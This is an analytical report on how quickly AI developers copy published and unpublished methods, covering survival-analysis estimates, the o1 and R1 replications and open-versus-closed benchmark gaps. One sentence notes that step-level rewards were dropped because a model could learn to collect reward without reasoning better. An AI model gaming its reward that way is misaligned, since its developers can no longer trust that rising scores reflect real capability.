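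If we stopped observing MiniMax, Alibaba and StepFun on the day each released its own design, and treated them as unfinished from then on, the estimate for 13.9 months would rise from 42% to 53%. Clark and colleagues warn that the standard methods work only if the people who leave a study are as likely to have the event later as those who stay. A company that has just built its own sparse attention is probably less likely to switch to DeepSeek's, so 53% is too high.

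A gap between the first and the typical adopter appears even when every developer behaves identically. Suppose each of eight developers has the same constant rate of adoption, 0.06 a month, and that they act independently. The chance that one developer has not adopted after t months is e^(−0.06t), which falls to one half at

t = ln 2 / 0.06 = 11.6 months.

The chance that none of the eight has adopted is that number multiplied by itself eight times, or e^(−0.48t), which falls to one half at

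t = ln 2 / 0.48 = 1.4 months.

The average wait for the first adopter is 1/0.48, or 2.1 months. One analyst could say that rivals copy a method in two months and another that they take twelve, and both would be correct about the same process. The two-month figure also depends on how many rivals the analyst watches, because adding developers shortens the wait for the first adopter even if no developer gets faster.

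The relevant figure depends on the decision. A company that wants to know when it will lose its only advantage should look at the first adopter, while a company selling a tool that works only with the new method needs to know when most developers will have it.

### Combining several methods

Every developer on the DSA panel was observed for the same length of time, so the Kaplan–Meier curve was just the share that had adopted. The formula is more useful for combining methods of different ages. The next calculation uses the same panel and five methods from the earlier table: DSA, Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), latent experts and index sharing. It excludes each inventor from the count for its own method, leaving 57 developer–method pairs. By 26 November 2026, 15 of these pairs had ended in adoption.

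| Period | Pairs under observation at the start | Adoptions | Share not adopted at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5.3 months | 57 | 3 | 95% |
| 5.3 to 10.8 months | 45 | 8 | 78% |
| 10.8 to 11.4 months | 28 | 1 | 75% |
| 11.4 to 12.9 months | 19 | 0 | 75% |
| 12.9 to 13.9 months | 10 | 3 | 53% |

A pair leaves the count at the end of a period if its method is too new to have been observed for longer. For example, nine index-sharing pairs leave after 5.3 months, and so count only toward the first row, because Z.ai had published that method only 5.3 months before the snapshot.

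The 15 completed adoptions took 9.0 months on average, but a developer has only a 12% chance of adopting within nine months, and 25% within a year, according to the curve. The average covers only developers that adopted, and a forecaster doesn't know in advance whether a given developer will.

The last row is less reliable than the rest. All ten of its pairs concern DSA, so the fall from 75% to 53% comes from one method. Clark and colleagues also note that estimates at the end of such curves are often too uncertain to interpret.

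The pooled figures also allow a rough check on the eight-developer arithmetic. Each developer had a 5.3% chance of adopting within six months, so if the twelve acted independently, the chance that at least one adopted would be 1 − 0.947¹², or 48%. At least one did so for two of the five methods, the closest match to 48% that five cases allow. A constant monthly rate fits less well. Fifteen adoptions over 584 months of combined observation give a rate of 0.026 a month. At that rate, the median time to the first adoption among twelve developers would be a little over two months, but the actual first adopters on the panel took 2.4, 4.4, 7.4, 7.8 and 9.1 months. These longer lags fit the earlier evidence that testing and training take months.

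### Why recent lags look short

The average lag in the table of adoption events is 19.2 months for multi-head latent attention (MLA), 11.5 for DSA, 9.6 for KDA, 9.4 for latent experts, 8.1 for mHC and 3.5 for index sharing. The later developers published a method, the shorter its average lag. As the case of index sharing showed, part of this decline is unavoidable, and a simple calculation shows how large that part can be.

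At the constant rate of 0.06 a month, the average developer takes 16.7 months. If a method came out T months ago, the lags observed so far have an average of

1/0.06 − T·e^(−0.06T) / (1 − e^(−0.06T)).

| Months since publication | Share adopted so far | Average lag observed so far | Share adopted within six months | Average lag of those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 76% | 9.2 months | 30% | 2.8 months |
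| 12 | 51% | 5.3 months | 30% | 2.8 months |
| 6 | 30% | 2.8 months | 30% | 2.8 months |

The observed average lag falls by more than two thirds between the oldest method and the newest, although every developer behaves the same way throughout, because slow adopters of a recent method haven't had time to appear in the data.

Epidemiologists call this right truncation. Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, illustrate it with people who had died of COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. People in that group whose symptoms began on 31 March must have died within five days, so their average time to death looks shorter than that of people who fell ill on 20 March, even if the disease had not changed.

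Truncation bias can be large enough to affect policy. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of the average COVID-19 incubation period that rose from 3.49 to 4.69 days after correction for truncation. To catch 99% of cases, quarantine would have to last ten days under the uncorrected estimate and fourteen under the corrected one. The paper also cites work showing that in a fast-growing epidemic with long delays, the bias can cut the estimated average by up to half. According to *Hospital length of stay for COVID-19 patients*, the bias is a particular problem when time is one of the predictors, as it is when a forecaster compares lags in 2024 with lags in 2026.

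Truncation is worse than censoring because the missing cases aren't recorded at all. A fixed panel shows that nine of eleven developers had not adopted index sharing by late November, but a list of adoptions omits those nine entirely. Seaman and colleagues show that such a list can be used to estimate the timing of events within the observed period, but not what share of all events that period covers. The four adoptions of index sharing would look the same whether they were nearly all that will ever happen or a small fraction.

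Some lags have the opposite bias. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) examines the age of the language models used in medical studies. The average lag there rises even if researchers don't change their behaviour, so an upward trend is weak evidence of a change.

Comparing methods over equal periods after publication, as with index sharing and DSA earlier, corrects for truncation if the forecaster measures the share of a fixed panel that adopted each method within the period. The data here allow two such periods, 5.3 months and 10.8 months, which are the full times observed since the publication of index sharing and mHC, respectively.

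| Method | Published | Average lag in the raw table | Panel adopters within 5.3 months | Panel adopters within 10.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLA | May 2024 | 19.2 months | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| DSA | September 2025 | 11.5 months | 1 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| KDA | October 2025 | 9.6 months | 0 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
| Latent experts | December 2025 | 9.4 months | 0 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| mHC | December 2025 | 8.1 months | 0 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
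| Index sharing | June 2026 | 3.5 months | 2 of 11 | Too early |

Most of the apparent speed-up disappears in the 5.3-month column, where only index sharing stands out. The 10.8-month column still rises from none to three, but Tencent adopted DSA three days after the period ended, and Moonshot's small Moonlight model used MLA within ten months of publication. Counting both would change the column to 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3. Copying may have become somewhat faster since 2024, but this table isn't enough to show that, and any claim that catch-up times are halving needs the same check.

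### Methods that nobody copied

The table of adoption events omits methods that no rival shipped, so any forecast based on it will overestimate the chance that a new method is copied. The gallery has at least one likely example, a compressed form of attention called CCA. Zyphra used it in a small model in May 2026, and no other developer's fact sheet had mentioned it by late November.

To avoid the bias, a forecaster should list methods when developers publish them and then follow all of them. Türkoğlu's 73 claims of architectural or training novelty would be a good starting list, because he took them from a random sample of reports regardless of whether anyone copied the ideas. Nobody appears to have followed them up. The panel has a similar weakness because it includes only developers that were active in late 2026. It omits those that stopped releasing models before then, which presumably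 stopped adopting methods too.

### Methods that arrive together

The Kaplan–Meier formula multiplies probabilities on the assumption that events happen independently, but the 15 adoptions in the pooled calculation came from only nine models. Baidu's ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base and Tencent's Hy4-preview account for three adoptions each.

If Baidu had released that model one month later, all three adoptions would have fallen outside the data, and the estimated chance of adoption within 13.9 months would have been 37% instead of 47%. A ten-point change from one company's schedule suggests that the data are worth closer to nine observations than fifteen. A forecaster can check how much the estimate depends on any single model by removing each one in turn and recalculating, which takes minutes with so few models.

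Bundling also makes it harder to know what a follower decided to copy. A developer that takes over a whole design, as Moonshot did with DeepSeek V3 for Kimi K2, may have wanted only one of its parts, and published tests rarely help it choose among them. Türkoğlu found that only 4 of the 40 reports in his sample state more than one training run, so even when a report credits a gain to one component, readers usually can't tell how much of the gain was due to chance. When a developer copies a whole design, it is safer to count it as one adoption than to give each component its own lag.

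### Updating on a handful of cases

Five adopters out of twelve is 42%, but such a small sample is compatible with a wide range of underlying rates. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026) reports a standard 95% range, the Wilson interval, for each of its estimates. For a single event among 97, the estimate is 1% and the interval runs from 0.2% to 5.6%. The same formula gives 19% to 68% for five of twelve, before any allowance for bundling.

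Bayesian updating handles a small sample by combining it with a starting estimate, the prior, which is given an explicit weight. Suppose we want to forecast whether at least one rival will ship a newly published method within six months. Rivals met that deadline for three of the eight methods in the earlier table: DSA, index sharing and, if Moonshot's Moonlight counts, Muon. They missed it for MLA, KDA, mHC, latent experts and GRPO.

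Let the prior be worth a imaginary successes and b imaginary failures. After s successes in n real cases, the estimate is

(a + s) / (a + b + n).

A forecaster with no prior opinion might set a and b to 1. Her estimate is then (1 + 3)/(2 + 8), or 40%, with a 90% range of 17% to 66%. If a rival copies the next method within six months, her estimate rises to 5/11, or 45%. Otherwise it falls to 4/11, or 36%. Another forecaster, who starts out convinced that rivals copy quickly, might set a to 6 and b to 2. The same eight cases lower his estimate from 75% to 9/16, or 56%. The two forecasters still differ by 16 points, and they will need many more cases before their priors stop mattering.

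The list leaves out methods that nobody copied, which could make the estimate too high. If there were two such methods for each of the eight listed, the record would be three successes in 24 cases, and the first forecaster's estimate would fall from 40% to 4/26, or 15%. The number of uncopied methods is a guess here, but this drop is larger than the difference between the two forecasters' estimates.

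Finally, the forecaster adjusts the base rate for what she knows about the new method. Suppose a rival has already published working code for it, and she judges this twice as likely if adoption is coming within six months as if it isn't. Her odds of adoption in that period rise from 40 to 60 to 80 to 60, a probability of 57%. The factor of two is her judgment, and writing it down lets others challenge it separately from the base rate.

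According to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), the outside view usually gives the more realistic estimate but may fail to predict outcomes outside all precedent. Updating doesn't remove this limit. All eight methods behind the 40% had a public description, so that figure is weak evidence about a method whose inventor publishes nothing.

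## Copying methods that were never published

Rivals have copied some undisclosed AI methods about as fast as open developers adopt published ones. OpenAI announced o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, without explaining how to build it. DeepSeek showed a working counterpart 69 days later, in November 2024. University researchers nearly matched AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, in about half a year. The first rival to use a published method in Raschka's gallery usually took between two and fourteen months. But many teams raced to match o1 and AlphaFold 2 because both were famous, and there is no record of undisclosed methods that no outsider has noticed.

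### GPT-3: a published method that took two years to copy

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. The paper gave the architecture, training process and settings, but OpenAI kept the weights private. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which Ben Cottier finished in late 2022, examines how others caught up through case studies of nine models. Cottier called a model GPT-3-like if it used all its parameters for every token and took at least 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. He counted a model as a replication only if it had the same architecture as the original, was trained from scratch, and had benchmark scores within 2% of the original's.

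DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. The first successful replication of GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, came 23 months after the paper. It scored about 2% below GPT-3 on average over 14 benchmarks, so it only just counts as successful. Researchers had to apply to download the weights.

Nobody outside DeepMind could have observed the seven-month lag at the time. DeepMind published Gopher only in December 2021, and Cottier dates the model a year earlier from an entry in the paper's appendix. This analysis counts adoption lags to publication, which makes the lag for the same model about 18 months. Cottier also estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for about four months and DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for about nine. When followers are secretive too, public dates make copying look slower than it was.

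Cottier considers computing power the main obstacle to copying GPT-3, followed by engineering expertise. He estimates that the computing for GPT-3, including trial runs, cost $49 million and that for OPT-175B cost $6 million, partly because Meta used newer chips that were up to six times as efficient. The information OpenAI withheld mattered much less. He estimates that the lack of open training code delayed Meta by two weeks and EleutherAI, an independent research collective with fewer resources, by two months. EleutherAI also saved about a month by reusing GPT-3's published settings. These are one researcher's judgments, and his range for EleutherAI's delay is one to six months, but even six months is only about a quarter of a 23-month lag.

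DeepMind and Google already had the chips, data and engineers to build a model like GPT-3. In Cottier's account, they hadn't realised how useful such models were, or how predictably they improved with size, until they saw GPT-3. He guesses that if OpenAI had published nothing, another developer would have made the same discovery about six months later, with a range of one to 18 months.

GPT-3 belongs with the published methods. Its 23-month lag measures how long a developer outside the leading few took to copy an expensive model using a published method, so it is not a valid base rate for how long secrecy protects a method.

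### AlphaFold 2: an outline and a lot of trial and error

Predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence is a long-standing problem in biology, and researchers compare their programs every two years in a blind test called CASP. At the end of November 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won that year's round by a wide margin. At the CASP conference, DeepMind described five features of the program. It started from the raw sequences of related proteins, used attention, passed information between a sequence track and a track of distances, and refined the atomic coordinates directly, and all of these parts were trained together. DeepMind did not disclose the specific architecture or the training details.

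*Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a three-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021) describes how a largely academic team worked from an outline of AlphaFold 2. "In the absence of a published method," they tried many ways of passing information between the parts of a network. A two-track version did considerably better than trRosetta, the next best method after AlphaFold 2 in the CASP14 competition. The best version they tested, RoseTTAFold, added a third track, absent from AlphaFold 2, that works on three-dimensional coordinates throughout.

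RoseTTAFold was still less accurate than AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho, estimates from the RoseTTAFold team's chart that RoseTTAFold averaged 80.3% and AlphaFold 2 averaged 90.2% on a measure of how closely a predicted shape matches the real one. RoseTTAFold would not count as a replication under Cottier's 2% rule. Baek and colleagues suggest that hardware limits on the size of their models may explain part of the difference.

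Ho describes the academics as getting "pretty close" within seven months. An earlier end date for the lag is also defensible, because an automated contest was already scoring RoseTTAFold's predictions on 15 May 2021, five and a half months after DeepMind's result. A forum message about the RoseTTAFold preprint, *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track network* (2021), shows that it was public by 16 June. The journal version appeared on 15 July, the same day DeepMind published its full method.

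Ho reports that RoseTTAFold took four weeks to train on 64 graphics chips. If the final run took one of the five and a half months, the team spent up to four and a half months working out and testing a design. A team with DeepMind's paper could have skipped much of that work.

### OpenAI's o1: three end dates

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024, and OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) is the public starting point for everyone who tried to copy it. The post disclosed that OpenAI had used large-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) to teach a model to work through a long chain of thought before answering, and that results kept improving with more of this training and more thinking time. It did not disclose the algorithm, the rewards or the data. OpenAI posted a few sample chains of thought but hid the raw ones from users, citing competitive advantage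 as one reason.

The academic project *O1 Replication Journey* (2024) logged its work from the day o1 was announced to 8 October. By then its training technique, using 327 examples, was beating a simpler one by about 8% on a maths test. This was far short of o1, but a generous analyst could count it as a working version after 26 days. By late November, *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* (2024) had compared seven replication efforts on how much they disclosed. One of them, from the Chinese company Kunlun, scored zero out of 100, so some copiers disclosed as little as OpenAI.

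Some of the public guesses about how o1 worked were wrong. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, December 2024) proposed a roadmap for reproducing the model. It put reinforcement learning at the core, which was right as far as anyone knows, but it also treated the model's thinking as a form of search, with the game-playing program AlphaGo as a precedent. DeepSeek had already tried that kind of search and given it up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project from DeepSeek's own report, explains why. Text offers exponentially more possible next moves than chess, and limiting the search to make it manageable could leave the model stuck on poor solutions. DeepSeek also abandoned rewards for individual reasoning steps, because the steps were hard to define and judge and a model could learn to collect the reward without reasoning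 better.

The method that worked was simpler. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes rewarding a model for reaching the correct final answer in the required format and letting it work out how to get there. During training, the model's single-attempt score on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics exam, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The end of the replication lag depends on which of DeepSeek's releases counts as the copy.

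| DeepSeek's release | Date | Lag from o1's announcement | What it matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Lite-Preview, usable through a chatbot | 20 November 2024 | 69 days, 2.3 months | o1-preview on two maths tests |
| R1, with weights and a paper | 20 January 2025 | 130 days, 4.3 months | o1 on maths and competitive coding |
| R1-0528, an update | 28 May 2025 | 258 days, 8.5 months | Close to newer models from OpenAI and Google |

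The November claim comes from DeepSeek (2024) itself. *DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview was announced today*, an outside reading of the results, rates the model stronger than o1-preview on maths, similar on coding and weaker on everything else. The November model had fewer parameters than the January one, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*. OpenAI had described two models, and o1-preview was the weaker, scoring 44.6% on the AIME against 74.4% for the full o1.

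In January, DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, compared with 79.2% for the December version of OpenAI's o1. R1 was behind on graduate-level science questions (71.5% to 75.7%) and well behind on short factual questions (30.1% to 47.0%). DeepSeek took the o1 scores from OpenAI's reports because it could not easily use the model from mainland China.

*Next-Level DeepSeek-R1* reports that by the end of May, R1-0528 was approaching OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. SemiAnalysis's figure for benchmark parity is also 8.5 months, but other improvements had gone into the model by then, so the figure is a capability gap and not the time needed to copy one method.

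The November date fits the replication lag best, because that lag ends with a working version. The January date matters more for forecasting when the method will be available to everybody, because DeepSeek released the weights and described the recipe then.

Both dates may make copying look faster than it was. DeepSeek published GRPO, the algorithm it used for R1, seven months before OpenAI announced o1, so it had probably done some of the work already. If DeepSeek was independently working on the same approach, the 69-day lag measures how far behind OpenAI it was and is weak evidence of how fast it copies. Epoch AI's essay also repeats hearsay that Anthropic reimplemented a reasoning model within about two weeks of the announcement. Ho finds this believable, but nobody has confirmed it, and OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it.

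OpenAI's Astra may eventually be a useful newer case to check against, if someone confirms the rumour that it loops some of its layers.

### Once one copier publishes, the secret is over

Few developers had anything comparable to o1 before January 2025. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) surveys the many attempts to replicate R1 within about three months of DeepSeek's paper. DeepSeek applied its recipe directly to a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, which then scored 47.0% on the AIME math exam. Another team started from the same model and reached 60.4% with a refined method called VAPO. Xiaomi reached 56.4% with its own model, which had only 7 billion parameters. Skywork's 32-billion-parameter model scored 79.7%, almost level with R1, but Skywork had started from a model that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's outputs.

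Secrecy therefore seems to slow mainly the first developer to copy a method, who has to work it out. If that developer then publishes, the others can use the published method. The first copy of o1 with a public recipe took 130 days, and the surveyed wave of copies followed within another 100, for a total of 230 days, or 7.6 months. Meta's replication of GPT-3 took three times that long because of the cost, even though the method was published.

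How soon smaller teams can copy an unpublished method depends on whether the first developer to copy it publishes the details. DeepSeek, which matched o1, publishes its methods. If only closed developers had matched o1, smaller teams might have waited much longer, and outsiders would have had no way to date the copying.

### The steps in a lag

A follower has to learn that something is possible, find out how to do it, test it on small models, run the full training and release the result. These steps can overlap, and the cases above give only a rough idea of how long each one takes.

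| Step | What shortens it | Evidence on its length |
|---|---|---|
| Learning that it is possible | An announcement, or a surprising score | About 6 months for GPT-3 without the paper, by Cottier's guess |
| Finding out how | Publication of the method | Up to 4.5 months for RoseTTAFold, small tests included |
| Testing at small scale | Good published tests, which are rare | Under 9 months for Moonshot's own KDA, with the full run included |
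| Training run | Starting from a finished model | 12 days for R1, 4 weeks for RoseTTAFold, perhaps 3 months for a new large model |
| Release | The follower's own decision | A year between Gopher's model date and its paper |

Publishing a method spares followers most of the work of figuring out how to do it and some of the testing, since they know which version to try. It doesn't shorten the training run or the wait for a release. Rivals can still learn from an announcement without a method that the idea works at full scale, which they can't learn from a paper on a small experiment. Ho compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one developer makes a breakthrough, others know it can be done and put their effort into it.

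Developers may also learn how an unpublished method works sooner than outsiders would guess. Besides reconstruction from public information, Ho lists gossip among researchers and staff moving between companies as ways that methods spread. No public record shows when such leaks happen, so outsiders can't tell from a short replication lag alone whether the follower worked the method out or was told about it.

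Copying would take time even with perfect knowledge of a rival's methods. Ho gives the example of a developer that knows how to reproduce a rival's innovations on the day the rival releases its model, but still has to launch a training run that takes, say, three months. He also notes that MiniMax and Z.ai use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, and concludes that copying has not spared them the computing needed for experiments. That conclusion is reasonable, but both companies also design their own methods, so some of that computing has nothing to do with copying.

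Followers with less computing power have to be more selective about what they test. According to Ho, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. He doubts that copying can make up for a gap that large, partly because richer developers can copy poorer ones too. A poorer developer probably runs fewer tests at once and starts large runs less often, so its lag is more likely to include a wait for its next model.

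### Retrofits and methods that need a new model

The lag for o1 was short in large part because its method is applied late in training. Pretraining, the first stage, uses general text and takes most of the time. Reinforcement learning like o1's happens in the shorter rounds that follow, so a developer can add it to a model it already has.

DeepSeek's figures suggest how little time this takes. It first tried the method on a model of about 30 billion parameters. It then trained R1-Zero, the version that learned from rewards alone, in about 198 hours on 512 chips, and R1 itself in about 80 more, for a total of less than 12 days. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, training and data preparation cost $294,000. These numbers leave out the base model, DeepSeek-V3, and the earlier experiments. V3 came out on 26 December 2024, only 25 days before R1, so the timing of R1's January release may reflect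 when the base model was ready as much as how long the method took.

Changing a network's basic wiring or its pretraining optimizer usually requires training a new model. Kimi K2 and GLM-5 were both new designs of this kind. Kimi K3.1 Pro is an exception among the architectural cases. Moonshot made it by retrofitting DSA to Kimi K3 and released it 100 days after K3.

The most useful thing to find out about an undisclosed method is whether a follower can add it to a finished model. If so, secrecy makes up a larger share of the adoption lag.

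### Copying the results without the method

Followers can also copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This can pass on some of the stronger model's abilities even if its developer never reveals how it created them. Ho calls the evidence patchy, but thinks distillation could let a developer get close to the best models with several times less computing power, which he considers a bigger help to poorer developers than copying methods. However, much smaller models gain less from distillation, the leader can keep its strongest models from the public, and developers will probably still need their own reinforcement learning to build strong reasoning in many fields. Hiding the raw chains of thought, as OpenAI did, also leaves followers with less to train on.

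Distillation can happen by accident. DeepSeek states that it did not deliberately train V3's base model on OpenAI's outputs, but it found many answers written by OpenAI's models on the web pages in its training data.

A follower may match a leader's benchmark score through distillation, better data or a bigger model without having the leader's method, so a matching score is a poor guide to when the method was copied. Evidence of replication has to come from the training itself, as it did with R1's paper.

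### Which published lags to use

The best comparison for undisclosed pretraining methods is published methods that also required training a new model. Five first adoptions from the earlier tables fit reasonably well: Kimi K2 with MLA, GLM-5 with DSA, Solar Open 2 with KDA, Motif 3 Beta with mHC and Kimi K3 with latent experts. Their lags from first publication range from 4.4 to 14.1 months, with a median of 7.4. The median lag from the inventor's later, larger model is only 2.9 months, but that is too short an estimate for a secret method because these followers could read about the idea for months before the larger model came out.

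Adding up the steps gives a similar estimate of roughly seven and a half months for the first copy, if working out the method and testing it takes up to 4.5 months, as it did for RoseTTAFold, and training a new model takes about three. The close match with 7.4 months is partly luck, because RoseTTAFold is a protein model rather than a language model and Ho's three months is only an illustration. Still, about seven months is a sensible starting estimate for the first copy of a conspicuous but undisclosed pretraining method.

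There are few published examples of followers copying methods that can be retrofitted to existing models. Alibaba took seven months to use GRPO, and the first copy of o1 took between two and four months. A starting estimate of three to five months is closer to the o1 figure, because followers put more effort into copying a method announced by a leading developer than one from a paper on a small maths model.

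Whether adoption lags are too long or too short as forecasts depends on how visible the method is. For a breakthrough that everyone can see, lags counted from a first paper are probably a little too long for the first copier, because rivals drop other work to catch up and the leader has already shown that the method works at full scale. The same lags are too short for the typical developer, who usually has to wait until somebody publishes the details.

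Adoption lags between open developers are far too short to forecast how soon rivals will copy methods they don't know about. A closed developer might have an optimizer or a way of selecting data that makes its models a little better every time, without producing any single result that others would try to explain. Such an advantage could last for years or disappear when one employee changes jobs. The only number for anything similar is Cottier's guess that somebody else would have taken one to 18 months to rediscover GPT-3, but by 2020 several companies were already training larger and larger models. Less obvious ideas could stay private for much longer.

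## How far open models trail closed ones on benchmarks

In 2026 the best open-weight models scored about as well as the best closed models of four to eight months earlier. Estimates differ because evaluators use different tests and different rules for deciding when an open model has caught up. DeepSeek V4 Pro's estimated lag, for example, ranges from two to eight months.

### From scores to months

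Plotted against time, the best closed score so far looks like a staircase. It stays flat until a company releases a better model, then jumps. The best open score forms a second, lower staircase. The gap in points is the vertical distance between the two, and the backward-looking gap is the horizontal distance.

The analyst needs one score per model to draw these lines, and no single benchmark can provide it for long. Once every strong model scores near the maximum, the benchmark can't rank them, and few people run old models on its harder replacement. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI addresses this by fitting a statistical model to the results of many benchmarks at once, estimating one capability score for each AI model and the difficulty of each benchmark. This puts two models on the same scale even if they share only some benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI's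 October 2025 table sets the scale by fixing the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Scores change when Epoch AI refits the index to new results. OpenAI's o3 scored 144.2 in the October 2025 table and 147.3 in the May 2026 table, while GPT-5 stayed at 150. The gap between them shrank from 5.8 points to 2.7, though neither model had changed.

The table in Epoch AI's May 2026 analysis allows a rough estimate of the gap in months. On 27 January 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scores 148.2. The first closed flagship to reach that level was GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, so the gap was 5.7 months. Z.ai released GLM-5.1 on 7 April, but it scores 149.94, just below GPT-5. On a strict reading GPT-5 was therefore still the comparison, and the gap kept growing, reaching 8.4 months by 19 April. The next day Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.6. The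 first closed flagship above that score was Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, so the gap fell to 5.0 months.

The average gap over all days is therefore larger than the average over release days, when the follower is closest. The yaroslavvb comparison described earlier counts only release days, which is one reason its gaps are short.

### Epoch AI's estimates since 2024

In 2024, before the index existed, Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed closed ones by about a year. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 after about 14 months, according to the analysis Epoch AI published on 30 October 2025. But the average gap from January 2023 to October 2025 was only 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3), or 7 points (interval 0 to 14).

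The intervals are wide partly because the gap sometimes vanished. Epoch AI rated Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released in July 2024, on a par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then the best closed model and only a month older. Two months later OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and closed models moved ahead again. According to an early 2025 Epoch AI page, the full o1 beat Phi-4, the best downloadable model at the time, by 20 percentage points on graduate-level science questions and by 29 on hard competition mathematics. Within weeks DeepSeek released R1, which narrowed the gap with o1 on the science questions to about four points, by DeepSeek's own figures.

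On 29 May 2026 Epoch AI put the average gap since January at four months and 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points. It called this slightly larger than the October figure. However, the October figure averages over score levels across nearly three years, while the new one averages over 148 days. Four months is also within the October figure's interval. The comparison supports "no detectable change" better than a widening gap, and it doesn't support a shrinking one.

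Gaps in particular fields are longer. On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on a cybersecurity version of the index, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Open models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly.

### What 8 points are worth in months

The 8-point gap of early 2026 converts into anything from four months to eight and a half.

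| Conversion | Working | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's matching, statistical ties allowed | Average over 148 days | 4 |
| Epoch AI's matching, open model must score higher | Same days, stricter rule | 6 |
| Average pace of the closed frontier | 8 ÷ 15 points a year × 12 | 6.4 |
| Time from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 | 7 August 2025 to 23 April 2026, for 8.2 points | 8.5 |

The four-month figure depends on a generous rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. Epoch AI refits the index many times, each time on a random sample of the benchmark results, drawn with replacement. An open model counts as level with an older closed model if it scores higher in at least 5% of these versions, so a model that is probably worse can count as having caught up. The rule also favours models that have taken few tests, because their scores vary more between versions. When Epoch AI required the open model's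 own score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

The third row assumes that the closed frontier rises at a steady rate. It rose from 130 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to 158.2 with GPT-5.5 in April 2026, or 15.3 points a year. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 it rose more slowly, at 11.6 points a year, so the same 8 points took longer. Epoch AI mentions these two models only to illustrate the size of the gap. OpenAI took 8.5 months to gain those points, and an open developer might take more or less time.

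Six months is a better starting figure than four for most forecasts. People who ask when an open model will match a closed one usually want to know when it will probably be as good, while the four-month rule requires only that it might be.

### Evaluations by government institutes

Two government bodies each run their own tests, including some that developers have never seen. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the standards agency NIST, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and concluded that it lagged the frontier by about eight months (CAISI, 2026). In DeepSeek's own results, it was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

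CAISI's method comes from the statistics of school exams. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ, and it sets the chance of success at

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

It fits all the abilities and difficulties together, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then rescales ability so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving.

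The eight-month estimate comes from comparing the trends of American and Chinese models over time, so strictly speaking it describes a gap between countries. On three mathematics benchmarks, V4 Pro scored 96% or 97%, within three points of GPT-5.5, but on PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%. An average over easy tests would have hidden most of the gap. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results.

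Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Z.ai had ranked the model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but it scored 41.7% on PortBench, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far open models trail closed ones on cyber skills, because the gap indicates how long defenders have before anyone can download today's best attack capabilities. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 tasks, from beginner to expert level. The open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. AISI also tested whether models could carry out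 long attacks on simulated networks by themselves. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

On AISI's own tests, the gap has narrowed to four to seven months, from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. But AISI cautions that this result doesn't predict whether open models will reproduce the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

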